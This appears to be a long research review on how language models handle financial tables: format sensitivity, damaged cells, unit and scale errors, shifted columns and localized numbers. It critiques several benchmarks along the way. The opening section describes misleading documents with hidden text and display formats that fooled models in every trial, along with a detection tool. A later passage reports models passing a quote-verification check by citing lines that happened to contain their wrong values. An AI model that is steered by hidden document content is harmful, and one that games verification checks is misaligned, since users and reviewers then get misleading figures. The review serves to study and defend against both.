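$$C(f) = \text{serialize}(\text{order}(\text{display}(\text{visible}(\text{atoms}(f)))))$$

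Prism collects all the text in the file, removes hidden text, applies the display formats, puts the pieces in order and writes out the result. For the budget total, it returns 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. The specification doesn't define the order of floating boxes and similar items, so for these Prism draws the page with two separate programs and has a vision-language model read both pictures. If the two readings differ, Prism reports the passage as ambiguous.

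Prism restored the on-screen meaning in all five scenarios. Li then made 28 more misleading documents with different values, wording and hiding places. The three models from the controlled test gave wrong answers all 84 times with markitdown's text and never with Prism's. But the new documents used the same four mechanisms as the originals, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

Prism can also check another extractor's output instead of replacing it. On 193 harmless files, this checking mode flagged five, a false positive rate of 2.6%, and none of them were spreadsheets. The main calculation takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 12 seconds for drawing and reading the pages. Only about 4% of the spreadsheets in Li's collection contained anything that would need the slower step.

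Prism does not yet read chart text or print headers in spreadsheets, and its main calculation missed text too small to see. It works only on Office files, so it offers no protection for PDF bank statements.

Giving the model displayed values can also cause problems, because rounding can make correct arithmetic look wrong. Suppose a workbook shows the example statement in whole units. The payment of 18.50 appears as 19, and the balances before and after it appear as 2,550 and 2,532. Subtracting 19 from 2,550 gives 2,531, so the row seems to contain an error even though the stored values add up exactly. For financial records, it would be safer to give the model both values, labelled as stored and displayed, but Li did not test this.

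### The same record in four formats

File type can affect a model's answer even when nothing is hidden or rescaled. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 1,000 cases in four formats: plain text, Markdown (text with simple layout marks), JSON (which labels each value with its field name) and CSV (rows of values separated by commas). They uploaded every version three times to file-processing services from four companies, for 48,000 runs in total.

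A quarter of the cases were credit-card records from a bank in Taiwan, used to predict whether the customer would default. The others were medical exam questions, decisions about medical priority and a test for discrimination. In the table, a flip means that at least two of the four formats led to different decisions. A shift means the facts cited to support the decision changed substantially between formats.

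| Service | Flips, credit cards | Flips, all cases | Shifts, credit cards | Shifts, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | 52.9% | 41.3% | 53.6% | 28.9% |
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 25.5% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 91.6% | 35.7% | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Long) | 77.1% | 49.5% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Average | 61.8% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 25.1% |

Google's 91.6% disagreement rate is higher than the 87.5% expected if each of the four predictions were a coin toss. Some formats must have made the service more likely to predict default and others less likely. For one customer, a 50-year-old married man with a single late payment in six months, the Google service predicted default from the Markdown file and cited the payment delay and the balance. It predicted no default from the JSON file and cited his age, sex and marital status. Zhang and colleagues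 did not report accuracy on the credit-card records, so these results show inconsistency but not which format gave better predictions.

Accuracy was measured on the two medical tasks. For decisions about medical priority, it averaged 93.1% with plain text and 67.9% with CSV, and one service's accuracy fell by 56 points. CSV may have lowered accuracy partly because it is an awkward format for describing a patient. A transaction log is naturally a table, so using CSV for it might reduce accuracy less.

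Some of the flips were also random. OpenAI's service gave the same decision on all three runs for more than 95% of the medical-priority cases in every format except CSV, where it did so for 14%. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over the three runs, but this lowered the flip rate across the two medical tasks by only 7 percentage points. Repeating a question helps little if the format leads the model to the same wrong answer each time.

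Their other remedy, format routing, worked much better. A small program converts each incoming file to whichever format did best in earlier tests of that service on that kind of task. Routing lowered the flip rate by 44.2 points, from 44.3%, on the medical tasks, the only ones they tried it on. That drop is weak evidence, because the four versions of a case can hardly produce different decisions once they are all in the same format. The gain in accuracy is better evidence. On medical-priority cases, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 69.9% with CSV to 98.7% after conversion to Markdown.

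The four models in this study were old or small by the time it appeared. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) tested somewhat newer ones and found that the choice between four text notations had no significant overall effect. The gap between a model's best and worst notation was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but at least 9.8 for the open-source models.

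Changing a table's format can change a model's individual decisions even when its overall accuracy stays about the same. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-6 Luna, on checking claims against general tables. Rewriting the tables as CSV changed 2.7% to 14.8% of decisions, depending on the system, although some of these changes involved invalid answers rather than reversals. Scores with CSV were within about two points of those with Markdown.

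No single format is best for every model. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested agents on questions about a large document collection, and 7 of 11 did better when tables were in HTML than in Markdown. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. A company would therefore need to retest its routing table whenever it changed its model.

Lenders would also need to test each format for fairness. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States, written as text in several formats. Some of the formats that produced more accurate decisions also widened the disparities between groups of applicants, so a system that chose formats by accuracy alone could make lending less fair.

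## Blank cells, wrong values and changed units

A table that an extractor copies faithfully may still have blank or wrong cells. Any one question depends on only a few cells, so damage to the rest shouldn't change the answer. Larsen and colleagues tested whether such damage affects language models, using V-FiLLM, their benchmark of questions about company accounts. Two models that answered nearly every question correctly on clean tables made many more errors when the researchers damaged cells that the questions didn't need. Some of the increase may come from how the researchers made the comparison, and their most dramatic result is hard to interpret.

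### A question as a tree

A program generates the V-FiLLM questions and calculates the answers. It starts with a table and the company, year, unit and financial concept for every cell. It then builds a tree whose leaves are cells and whose other nodes are operations, such as subtraction, a ratio, a growth rate or an average. Templates turn the tree into an English question. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions may be ambiguous.

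The depth of a tree is the number of operations on the longest path from the answer down to a cell. Looking up one company's total assets has a depth of 0, and finding the larger of two companies' total assets has a depth of 1. One depth-2 question asks for the 2024 operating income of NovaStar Technologies, an invented company:

$$\text{operating income} = (\text{revenue} - \text{cost of goods sold}) - \text{operating expenses}$$

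The inner subtraction gives a gross profit of $100,535, which could come from revenue of $250,000 and cost of goods sold of $149,465, for example. The outer subtraction gives an operating income of $80,626, so operating expenses must be $19,909. The table has no entry for operating income and the question doesn't include the formula, so the model has to supply the formula itself.

Only those three cells affect the answer. NovaStar's cash, its 2023 revenue and every other company's costs could change, and operating income would still be 80,626. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, express this idea with two sets. E is the set of cells that contain an error, and D(Q) is the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to question Q. The critical cells are those in both:

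$$C = E \cap D(Q)$$

Larsen and colleagues damage only cells outside the tree, which should leave C empty and make every change answer-preserving.

Cells outside the tree can still be useful for checking. For a question about the rent in the example statement, the tree is a single cell containing -1,100.00, but a model might also check that figure against the balances, which lie outside the tree. If a tester had garbled one of those balances, the figures would conflict, and the model might reasonably respond with a question about which one was wrong. A test that accepts only 1,100.00 would count that response as an error.

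### The damage and the scores

The benchmark has two kinds of table. One follows the layout of a 10-Q, the quarterly report that US public companies file with the regulator. Larsen and colleagues describe these filings as synthetic in one part of their paper and as real in another. The other kind is a simplified synthetic statement with consistent column names and units, covering six companies in each prompt. They ran seven tests on each:

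- **Missing values:** random cells become blank, as in an incomplete filing.
- **Garbage values:** a cell contains -1, minus ten million, a trillion or the word "ERROR" instead of its true value.
- **Look-alike characters:** letters replace similar digits, such as S for 5, in imitation of OCR errors.
- **Rows from other companies:** rows change places with other companies' rows, as might happen when someone merges files badly.
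- **Irrelevant text:** the question gains a rumour, a remark about market sentiment or a statement about another company, while the table stays intact.
- **Changed units:** the paper gives scores for this test but no definition.
- **Combined:** all the damage occurs together, in proportions that the paper does not give.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run.

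| Damage | Gemma-31B, filings | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, filings | Gemma-31B, simplified | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Missing values | 78 | 72 | 59 | 44 |
| Garbage values | 82 | 70 | 54 | 42 |
| Look-alike characters | 82 | 76 | 72 | 53 |
| Rows from other companies | 85 | 78 | 58 | 44 |
| Irrelevant text | 82 | 79 | 77 | 65 |
| Changed units | 3 | 22 | 57 | 38 |
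| Combined | 26 | 17 | 48 | 43 |

With cells blanked in simplified statements, Gemma had a robustness ratio of 0.60 and DeepSeek had one of 0.46. Blanking cells did less harm in filings. The difference could simply be due to how many cells were blanked, which Larsen and colleagues do not report.

Several of Larsen and colleagues' conclusions don't match these scores. They call look-alike characters the most effective perturbation, but changed units did by far the most harm on filings, and on simplified statements only irrelevant text did less harm than look-alikes. They also write that Gemma beat DeepSeek on all seven tests in both kinds of table, but Gemma lost one of the 14 comparisons, scoring 3% on changed units in filings against DeepSeek's 22%.

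The published average drops are slightly off as well. Averaging the six single kinds of damage gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Model and table | Published drop | Recalculated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, filings | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek, filings | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| Gemma, simplified | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek, simplified | 47.0 | 47.9 |

Including the combined test doesn't reproduce the published figures either. The errors are small, but an average is a poor summary of these results because changed units account for more than half of Gemma's average drop on filings. Without that test, the average drop would be 16.6 points.

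### How much of the loss comes from the damage

Each damaged score comes from 100 questions. For a score of 78%, the usual 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

Gemma's accuracy with blank cells could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 86%. Its scores on filings with the five milder kinds of damage range only from 78% to 85%, which is too close to show which kind is worst. Most of the losses on simplified statements are far too large to be due to chance.

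The clean baseline is a bigger problem because it comes from a separate run of 250 questions of mixed depth, so the clean and damaged scores may come from questions of different difficulty. Depth has a large effect on scores for filings. When Larsen and colleagues asked 100 clean questions at each depth, Gemma scored 100% at depth 1, 98% at depth 2, 70% at depth 3 and 72% at depth 4. The average is 85%, which is no higher than its score with other companies' rows mixed in.

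Gemma scored 98.4% in the baseline run, so at most about 6% of those questions can have been at depth 3 or 4, assuming they were as hard as in the depth test. If the damaged sample had a larger share of deep questions, Gemma's accuracy would have fallen even without any damage. The effect of the milder damage on filings could be close to zero or as high as 20 points. Rerunning the same 100 questions on undamaged tables would isolate the effect of the damage.

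The results for simplified statements are more reliable. At depths 1 to 5, Gemma averaged about 91% on clean tables and DeepSeek about 85%. Even irrelevant text left Gemma 14 points below its clean-table average and DeepSeek 20 points below, and blank or garbage cells left both more than 30 points below.

Both models showed this weakness, so it isn't peculiar to one developer, but two models are too few to show whether stronger ones share it, and each was tested with only one table format. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models that could write and run code. They changed general spreadsheets and CSV files in 12 ways that kept the correct answer the same, including reordering rows, renaming headers and adding columns, and human experts checked every example. Of the questions it had answered correctly before the change, the most robust model, Claude Sonnet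 5, then failed an average of 9.1%.

Shi and colleagues did not insert garbage values or OCR errors, so their test may be milder. Models struggled most when they had to combine related tables or when a change affected which rows counted as data. One such change added rows explicitly marked as not being observations. Bank statements have similar rows, such as an opening balance or a subtotal carried forward to the next page, which a model could mistake for transactions.

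### What changed units could mean

Gemma's 3% on filings is the benchmark's most dramatic score. Larsen and colleagues take it as a sign that the two models largely ignore the units stated above the figures. But they don't explain what they changed or how they treated the correct answer. If the NovaStar accounts were in thousands of dollars, the test could have worked in at least three ways:

- **The values and the label both change to millions.** Operating income is now 80.626 million dollars, which is the same amount of money. A model that gives this answer is right, but a program that compares 80.626 with 80,626 would mark it wrong.
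- **Only the label changes, from thousands to millions.** The correct answer becomes a thousand times larger. If the answer key stays the same, a model that ignores the label passes and a model that reads it may fail.
- **Only cells outside the tree change units.** The answer stays the same, and an error is the model's fault.

Larsen and colleagues state that they perturbed only cells that the question doesn't need, which suggests the last version. A model that ignored unit labels would then still answer correctly, because the cells it needed had not changed. Their explanation for the low score is therefore hard to reconcile with their description of the test.

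The combined test raises further doubt. Gemma scored 26% with all the damage together but 3% with changed units alone, a gap too large to be chance. If the combined test changed the units in the same way for every question, that would mean the other damage improved accuracy. More likely, the unit change or the marking differed between the tests.

An explicit grading rule prevents this kind of confusion. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look up financial data, counts "13.359 million" and "13,359 thousand" as the same answer. Without such a rule, or at least a definition of the change, we can't use Gemma's 3% to estimate how often models misread units.

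### Unit errors in undamaged records

The evidence of unit errors in ordinary filings is better. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on 1,000 questions about 90 recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. Each model had to give a value, its scale, the page number and an exact supporting quotation, and a program checked that the quotation was on that page and contained the value.

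On questions that the pages could answer, the models gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57% were scale or unit errors, such as reporting thousands as millions, and another 30% used a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column. The scale and unit errors made up about 540 of 8,750 answers, or 6%. Some of the unit errors were hard to avoid, because 30 questions came with a page that didn't state the unit. Excluding those questions lowers the share of unit errors from 57% to 54%.

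Nandula's program couldn't detect a unit error because the quoted digits were correct. Telling a model that its answer had failed a check and letting it try again didn't reduce the number of wrong answers that passed, and significantly increased it for four models. A model could satisfy the program by finding a line that contained its wrong value. Longer reasoning cut the number of wrong answers that passed from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, and lowered it for the other four ranked models with a reasoning mode.

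Unit errors can occur when the heading that gives the unit is far from the figures. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) studied the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where headings give amounts in either lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million rupees). The heading that set the unit was a median of 13 lines above a row of figures, and in one case 143 lines. Software for searching long documents often splits them into chunks and passes only a few to the model. With chunks of 800 characters, 67.4% of those containing figures had no unit. A model reading one of them could be wrong by a factor of 100, and the error could not be detected from the chunk alone.

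Copying the heading into each chunk nearly eliminated missing units. With 2,000-character chunks, the share without a unit fell from 18.0% to 0.3%, although 28.9% still had no fiscal year. If software splits up a bank statement that gives its currency only on the first page, the currency also needs to be copied into each chunk.

Models also make unit errors when the text contains all the information they need. *FinChain* (2025) found unit or precision errors in 1.5% to 6% of six models' answers to 200 financial problems. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found 301 errors by a Mistral model on non-financial unit-conversion tasks, 265 of which were off by an exact power of ten. In one case, the model labelled a number of centimetres as metres. This pattern is useful for checking, since a total exactly 1,000 times larger than expected is more likely to be a unit error than a misread digit.

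Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked maths problems in which an intermediate result was correct but in a different unit, such as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the changed unit in that example and recovered, while GPT-4o mini used a converted figure in another and gave a wrong answer. But many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so the marking may have counted some correct answers as wrong.

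### Why unneeded cells might matter

Damage outside the tree may lower accuracy by making the table harder to navigate, though Larsen and colleagues did not test the cause. When a program serializes a table, an empty cell becomes two separators in a row, with nothing to show which column it belongs to. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) describes a model that had to find the periods when a team had no shirt sponsor and wrongly included rows where a different column was blank. Code that kept the table's columns intact avoided the mistake.

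That is a single worked case, so it shows that blanks can cause such errors but not how often. Ravnik and colleagues also blame lost structure for wrong row and column choices in their private-equity workbooks, but they tested only one conversion method. It turned blank cells into runs of commas and gave the model no row or column numbers. Lost structure also doesn't explain errors from garbage values, which leave every separator in place.

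Ordinary carelessness may also help explain the V-FiLLM results. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model look for cells that a response had misquoted or left out. They found such errors in 33.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses to questions about company reports, even though the tables were undamaged. Telling the model to use only the table and quote it exactly reduced the rate on Wikipedia tables only from 14.0% to 12.5%. But carelessness alone can't explain the V-FiLLM results, because a model that reads the wrong cell will usually give a wrong answer whether or not that cell is damaged. The damage would have to make such slips more common.

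It might do so by drawing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, rearranged Wikipedia tables and measured how the spread of attention changed in a small Llama model. Larger changes accompanied larger losses of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90. But this figure appears to rest on only five kinds of rearrangement, and a correlation doesn't show that the shift in attention caused the errors.

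Researchers have studied irrelevant text more thoroughly. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added it to 11 sets of general tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document added, and to 48.0 with a passage written to resemble the question. The passages that most resembled the question also led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer passages did not lengthen the reasoning, so similarity seems to matter more than length. In a separate test on simple arithmetic, a Qwen model's attention to the irrelevant words was much higher when it answered incorrectly. This is closer to a direct test of distraction, but it doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors.

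If the same holds for financial tables, another company's revenue should distract a model more than a rumour about the market. The results on simplified statements fit this prediction, since rows from other companies did more harm than irrelevant text. On filings, the two had similar effects.

A small amount of irrelevant material may cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) generally found that, in questions that drew on several documents, the first 10% of misleading passages accounted for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy. Removing half the irrelevant material from a record might therefore help less than expected.

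Distraction also matters more in longer calculations. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a design similar to V-FiLLM's to school maths, adding facts the solution did not need. On five-step problems, Grok-3 Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one irrelevant fact and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Larsen and colleagues did not break down their scores on damaged inputs by number of steps, so it is unclear whether financial questions follow the same pattern.

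A simpler explanation for the drops in V-FiLLM accuracy, which nobody has tested, is that a trillion in one cell and "ERROR" in another lead a model to treat the whole table as unreliable. It might then refuse to answer or try to repair correct figures. Sorting the wrong answers into refusals, attempted repairs, values read from the wrong cell and arithmetic errors would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Larsen and colleagues report only accuracy.

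### Marking errors and training models

Zhang and colleagues found that marking the bad cells did little to help when the errors affected the answer. They took 154 questions about general tables and gave three models either a table with the relevant errors marked or one that people had repaired. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher with the repaired tables. The marked tables were not clearly better than the originals. A model given a marked error still has to work out the correct figure or determine whether to drop the row.

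The damaged cells in V-FiLLM are irrelevant, so a model would only have to ignore them. Marking them might work better there, but Larsen and colleagues did not try it.

Training can help models ignore irrelevant material, depending on the method. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples with distracting text, and its average score with misleading passages fell from 24.6 to 16.7. When they instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, with an extra reward for picking out the useful information, the score rose to 33.4.

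Larsen and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 608 worked solutions whose final answers matched the key. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy on 90 held-out questions rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, a gain of four questions. This was the best of eight settings compared on the same 90 questions, so part of the gain may be luck. On FinQA, a separate set of questions about company reports, the fine-tuned model answered 32 of 100 correctly, up from 27 before fine-tuning.

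Splitting a question into steps produced a larger gain for one weak model. In the NovaStar example, the user first asks for gross profit and then for operating income. On simplified statements, splitting questions raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 55.2% to 86.8% but lowered DeepSeek's from 95.6% to 88.0%. Larsen and colleagues tested both fine-tuning and step-by-step questions only on undamaged tables, so neither result shows that a model would cope better with blanks, garbage or changed units.

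## Shifted columns, split rows and swapped decimal marks

V-FiLLM damaged only cells that its questions didn't need. A shifted column or a swapped decimal mark can affect the figure a question asks about, in which case a model has to repair the record before it can answer.

### Four faults in the example statement

Suppose an export moves the balance column of the example statement down one row.

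| Date | Description | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Opening balance | | |
| 02/03 | Salary | +2,450.00 | 1,200.00 |
| 03/03 | Rent | -1,100.00 | 3,650.00 |
| 05/03 | SQ *GREENLEAF 0417 | -18.50 | 2,550.00 |
| 07/03 | Transfer in | +0.02 | 2,531.50 |
| 09/03 | Energy | -94.60 | 2,531.52 |
| | | | 2,436.92 |

A model asked for the balance after the rent payment may now answer 3,650.00 instead of 2,550.00. A careful person could repair this table. The opening balance is blank, and the last balance has no transaction beside it. The arithmetic also points to a shift, because the balance rises by 2,450.00 between the salary row and the rent row, which is the amount of the salary. If a is the amount in a row and b the balance printed there, an intact statement and a shifted one follow different rules:

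$$\text{intact: } b_i = b_{i-1} + a_i \qquad \text{shifted: } b_{i+1} = b_i + a_i$$

The second rule holds for every transaction in the table, so moving the column up one row fixes all of them at once.

Long descriptions often wrap onto a second line, which an extractor may turn into a separate row. The Greenleaf payment could become one row with the date and "SQ *GREENLEAF", and another with "0417", -18.50 and 2,531.50. The statement would then seem to list six transactions. A program that deletes rows without a date would lose the payment and calculate total spending of 1,194.60 instead of 1,213.10. A person can rejoin the two rows because one has no amount and the other has no date.

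If a salary appears as 2.450,00, software that expects a decimal point may read it as 2.45. A person can work out the right value because a thousands separator can't come after the decimal mark. This is harder if the export also drops final zeros after the decimal mark. An opening balance of 1.200, a salary of 2.450 and a new balance of 3.650 add up whether the point marks thousands or decimals. A figure such as 18,5 elsewhere in the file would show that the comma is the decimal mark, because three digits must follow a thousands separator.

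On its own, the date 02/03 could mean 2 March or 3 February, and the balances don't help. The full example statement has no day above 12 that would settle the order. With the month first, its dates would be 3 February, 3 March, 3 May, 3 July and 3 September, which are still in order. A person would choose 2 March because a monthly statement can't run from February to September. A model given only the salary row doesn't have that clue and should say that the date is ambiguous.

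### Microsoft's tests on damaged tables

*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tests how language models handle similar faults in general-knowledge tables, not financial records.

The first version of the study, posted in January, had 50 questions. Experts damaged each table in a way that a person could easily repair and that didn't change the correct answer. A model passed a question if any of three tries gave exactly the right answer. Given the tables as text and the ability to run code, GPT-5.2 correctly answered every question about the clean tables and 78% of those about the damaged ones. GPT-5.1 fell from 96% to 48%. TableGPT2-7B, a small model fine-tuned for tables, fell from 48% to 12%.

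A later version has 506 questions about damaged versions of 316 tables and adds two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A program first produced 3,891 damaged versions of tables. Claude Opus 4.5 and then five human annotators removed unsuitable ones, including those in which the damage didn't change how to calculate the answer. The scores therefore probably understate accuracy on records with faults in random places. Some questions may also lack a clear answer, since the annotators agreed on only 83% of a sample checked in duplicate.

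Dutta and colleagues call damage semantic if it changes how a value or label reads, and structural if it changes where values sit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received the data as text and could run code. "Warned" means the prompt included an instruction to correct any inconsistencies, such as shifted rows or columns, before analyzing the data.

| Damage | Questions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, warned | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, warned |
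|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic* | | | | | |
| Look-alike characters | 101 | 64 | 79 | 79 | 91 |
| Stray characters | 38 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong labels | 32 | 53 | 69 | 75 | 81 |
| Swapped decimal marks | 70 | 74 | 86 | 90 | 91 |
| *Structural* | | | | | |
| Vertical shift | 61 | 36 | 36 | 52 | 57 |
| Horizontal shift | 56 | 73 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Merged cells or rows | 95 | 57 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
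| Split rows or columns | 31 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 94 |
| Footnotes inside cells | 22 | 68 | 64 | 77 | 82 |

When not warned about damage, the two models averaged about 73% accuracy with semantic damage and 64% with structural damage across every way of supplying the table. Vertical shifts and merges account for this gap. Both models were better at rejoining split rows than at reading look-alike characters, so "structural damage" is too broad to predict how a model will do.

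The slipped balance column is a vertical shift, the type both models handled worst. In the first version of the study, models tended to remove misaligned columns and empty cells as clutter instead of moving the values back. On the example statement, this would delete the blank opening balance and the leftover 2,436.92, which are the clearest signs of what went wrong. Dutta and colleagues suggest that training encourages models to concentrate on a table's headers and first few rows, but they did not test this explanation.

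### Warnings, code and training

The models received the tables as text, as an image or only as a file to open with code. The next table gives overall accuracy in percent, calculated by averaging the published scores for the nine types of damage, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

| Input | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, warned | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 61 | 64 | 72 | 76 |
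| Text, with code | 65 | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| Image | 58 | 60 | 63 | 68 |
| Image, with code | 66 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| File only, with code | 65 | 74 | 75 | 83 |

The study's headline accuracy of 68% matches the average of the ten scores obtained without a warning, so it combines results from a stronger and a weaker model, and from good and poor setups. The best of these setups, Claude Opus 4.6 with text and code, answered 399 of the 506 questions correctly (78.85%).

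Without code, GPT-5.4 scored 3 points higher with text than with an image, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9 points higher. Code narrowed the difference between text and images. In the first version of the study, GPT-5.2 usually corrected the damage before answering, but with images it often reasoned from the faulty table first and detected the problem later.

A warning raised the average from 68% to 74%, and it helped more when the model could also run code. For GPT-5.4 with text, the warning alone added 3 points, code alone added 4, and both together added 13. A warning takes only one sentence in a prompt, so lenders have little reason to leave it out of their software.

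Neither remedy solved vertical shifts. The best overall setup, Claude Opus 4.6 with text, code and a warning, answered 57.38% of those questions correctly. The same model reached 70.49% when it had only the file and had to inspect it with code. The difference is eight questions out of 61 and could be chance. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 43%.

Dutta and colleagues also suggest that warnings can make a model over-correct, because GPT-5.4's accuracy on vertical shifts fell slightly in some setups when it was warned. Each fall amounts to one or two questions, too few to support that conclusion. Over-correction would matter more on clean tables, which a warned model might "repair" unnecessarily. The first version of the study gives only one score on clean tables per setup, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

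More specific instructions may help further. Using imperfect general tables, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen Plus a list of suspected errors and varied only the instructions for handling them. Detailed rules, including when to correct a value, drop its row or leave it alone, raised accuracy by 6.4 points over general guidance. Removing the formatting rules lowered accuracy.

Fine-tuning takes more resources, and the evidence that it helps is weaker. Dutta and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-4B, on worked answers to questions about clean and damaged tables. The answers followed fixed steps of scanning the table, calculating and concluding, with extra steps for flagging and repairing any fault. The researchers included clean tables to teach the models to distinguish them from damaged ones.

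The gains were uneven, but the gain on any one type of damage is unreliable because the test used only about 100 damaged questions. Roughly a dozen of those would be vertical shifts and four would be footnotes. General training on tables doesn't seem to teach models to repair them. TableLLM-7B, another small model fine-tuned for tables, got every question about horizontal shifts and split rows or columns wrong when it had no warning.

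### Unfamiliar numbers and dates

A whole file may also use an unfamiliar notation consistently, as a German bank statement does. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats. When the models could answer in any format, three did fairly well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly. When they had to answer in the question's format, they did worst with the 922.436,38 style.

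In a statistical analysis that also accounted for the operation and the length of the numbers, this style had a coefficient of -2.259 relative to 922,436.38. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about a tenth as high:

$$e^{-2.259} \approx 0.10$$

A model that was right 90% of the time in the English style would therefore be right about 48% of the time in the European style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mostly failed in the European style by calculating the wrong number, not by misplacing a separator. Telling the models which marks the problem used made almost no difference, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%.

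*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested five small models on translating sentences between English and German. The sentences came from parliamentary debates, medical documents and news commentary, and each number or date earned one point for its value and one for its format. Qwen3-4B, the best model, scored 92.2% on numbers translated into German and 87.9% on numbers translated into English. It did worse on dates, scoring 81.4% into German and 64.1% into English.

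Stating the conventions of both languages in the prompt raised the average over all five models from 50.3% to 53.3%. Asking the models to explain their steps lowered it to 40.2%. Both studies suggest that converting the numbers with a program before the model reads them works better than putting a rule in the prompt, provided the program knows which country's notation the file uses.

Tests of ambiguous dates are less informative, because they tend to accept either reading. Kaye's scoring program allowed both British and American order. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) asked for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025 and accepted both 18 November 1997 and 17 December 1997. This is fair when a date has no context, but on a bank statement the other rows often show which reading is right, and neither study measured whether models use those rows.

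### Small changes in business tasks

Companies often change the wording, layout or language of a prompt when they reuse it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) measures how such changes affect 11 models. The researchers, who work at the business-software company ServiceNow, built their tests from 420 invented IT-support problems and used no financial records. The models summarized cases and chats, answered questions from documents and filled in forms.

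The score is 100 minus the percentage of answers that changed in both meaning and rated quality. If 50 of 100 answers changed in meaning and 15 of those also changed in quality, the score would be 85. Changes in quality count whether the answer got better or worse, so the score measures consistency rather than accuracy.

| Change | Average score | Drop from repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt repeated) | 94.3 | |
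| Spelling, spacing, punctuation or tone | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Requested output format | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, output in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Whole task in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

Repeating an identical prompt alone lowered the score by nearly 6 points, so the table measures each drop from that baseline. The format changes affected the answer the model had to write rather than the document it read, so they don't test the effect of sending the same record as CSV or JSON.

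Averages hid some severe failures. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, came third overall with 89.4, ahead of the much larger GPT OSS 120B with 87.3. But it scored 96.3 when asked for Markdown and only 58.0 when asked for YAML, a common format for structured data. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.8 on repeated prompts to 53.4 when the input and output languages differed. A lender who needs a particular format or language would have to test it directly.

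GPT-4.1 finished second among the models tested, but this result deserves some caution because the model also wrote the test data and judged most of the answers.

### One loan application in several forms

Azime and colleagues tested ten open models on three public datasets of 614, 1,000 and 1,451 loan applications, holding back a fifth of each for testing. They used a program to write each application in JSON and six other formats. The table shows four of these formats for an invented applicant.

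| Form | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 45, sex: male, loan duration: 24 months, purpose: car} |
| GReaT | age is 45, sex is male, loan duration is 24 months, loan purpose is car |
| Text | The age is 45. The sex is male. The loan duration is 24 months. The purpose is car. |
| LIFT | A 45-year-old male is applying for a loan for 24 months for a car. |

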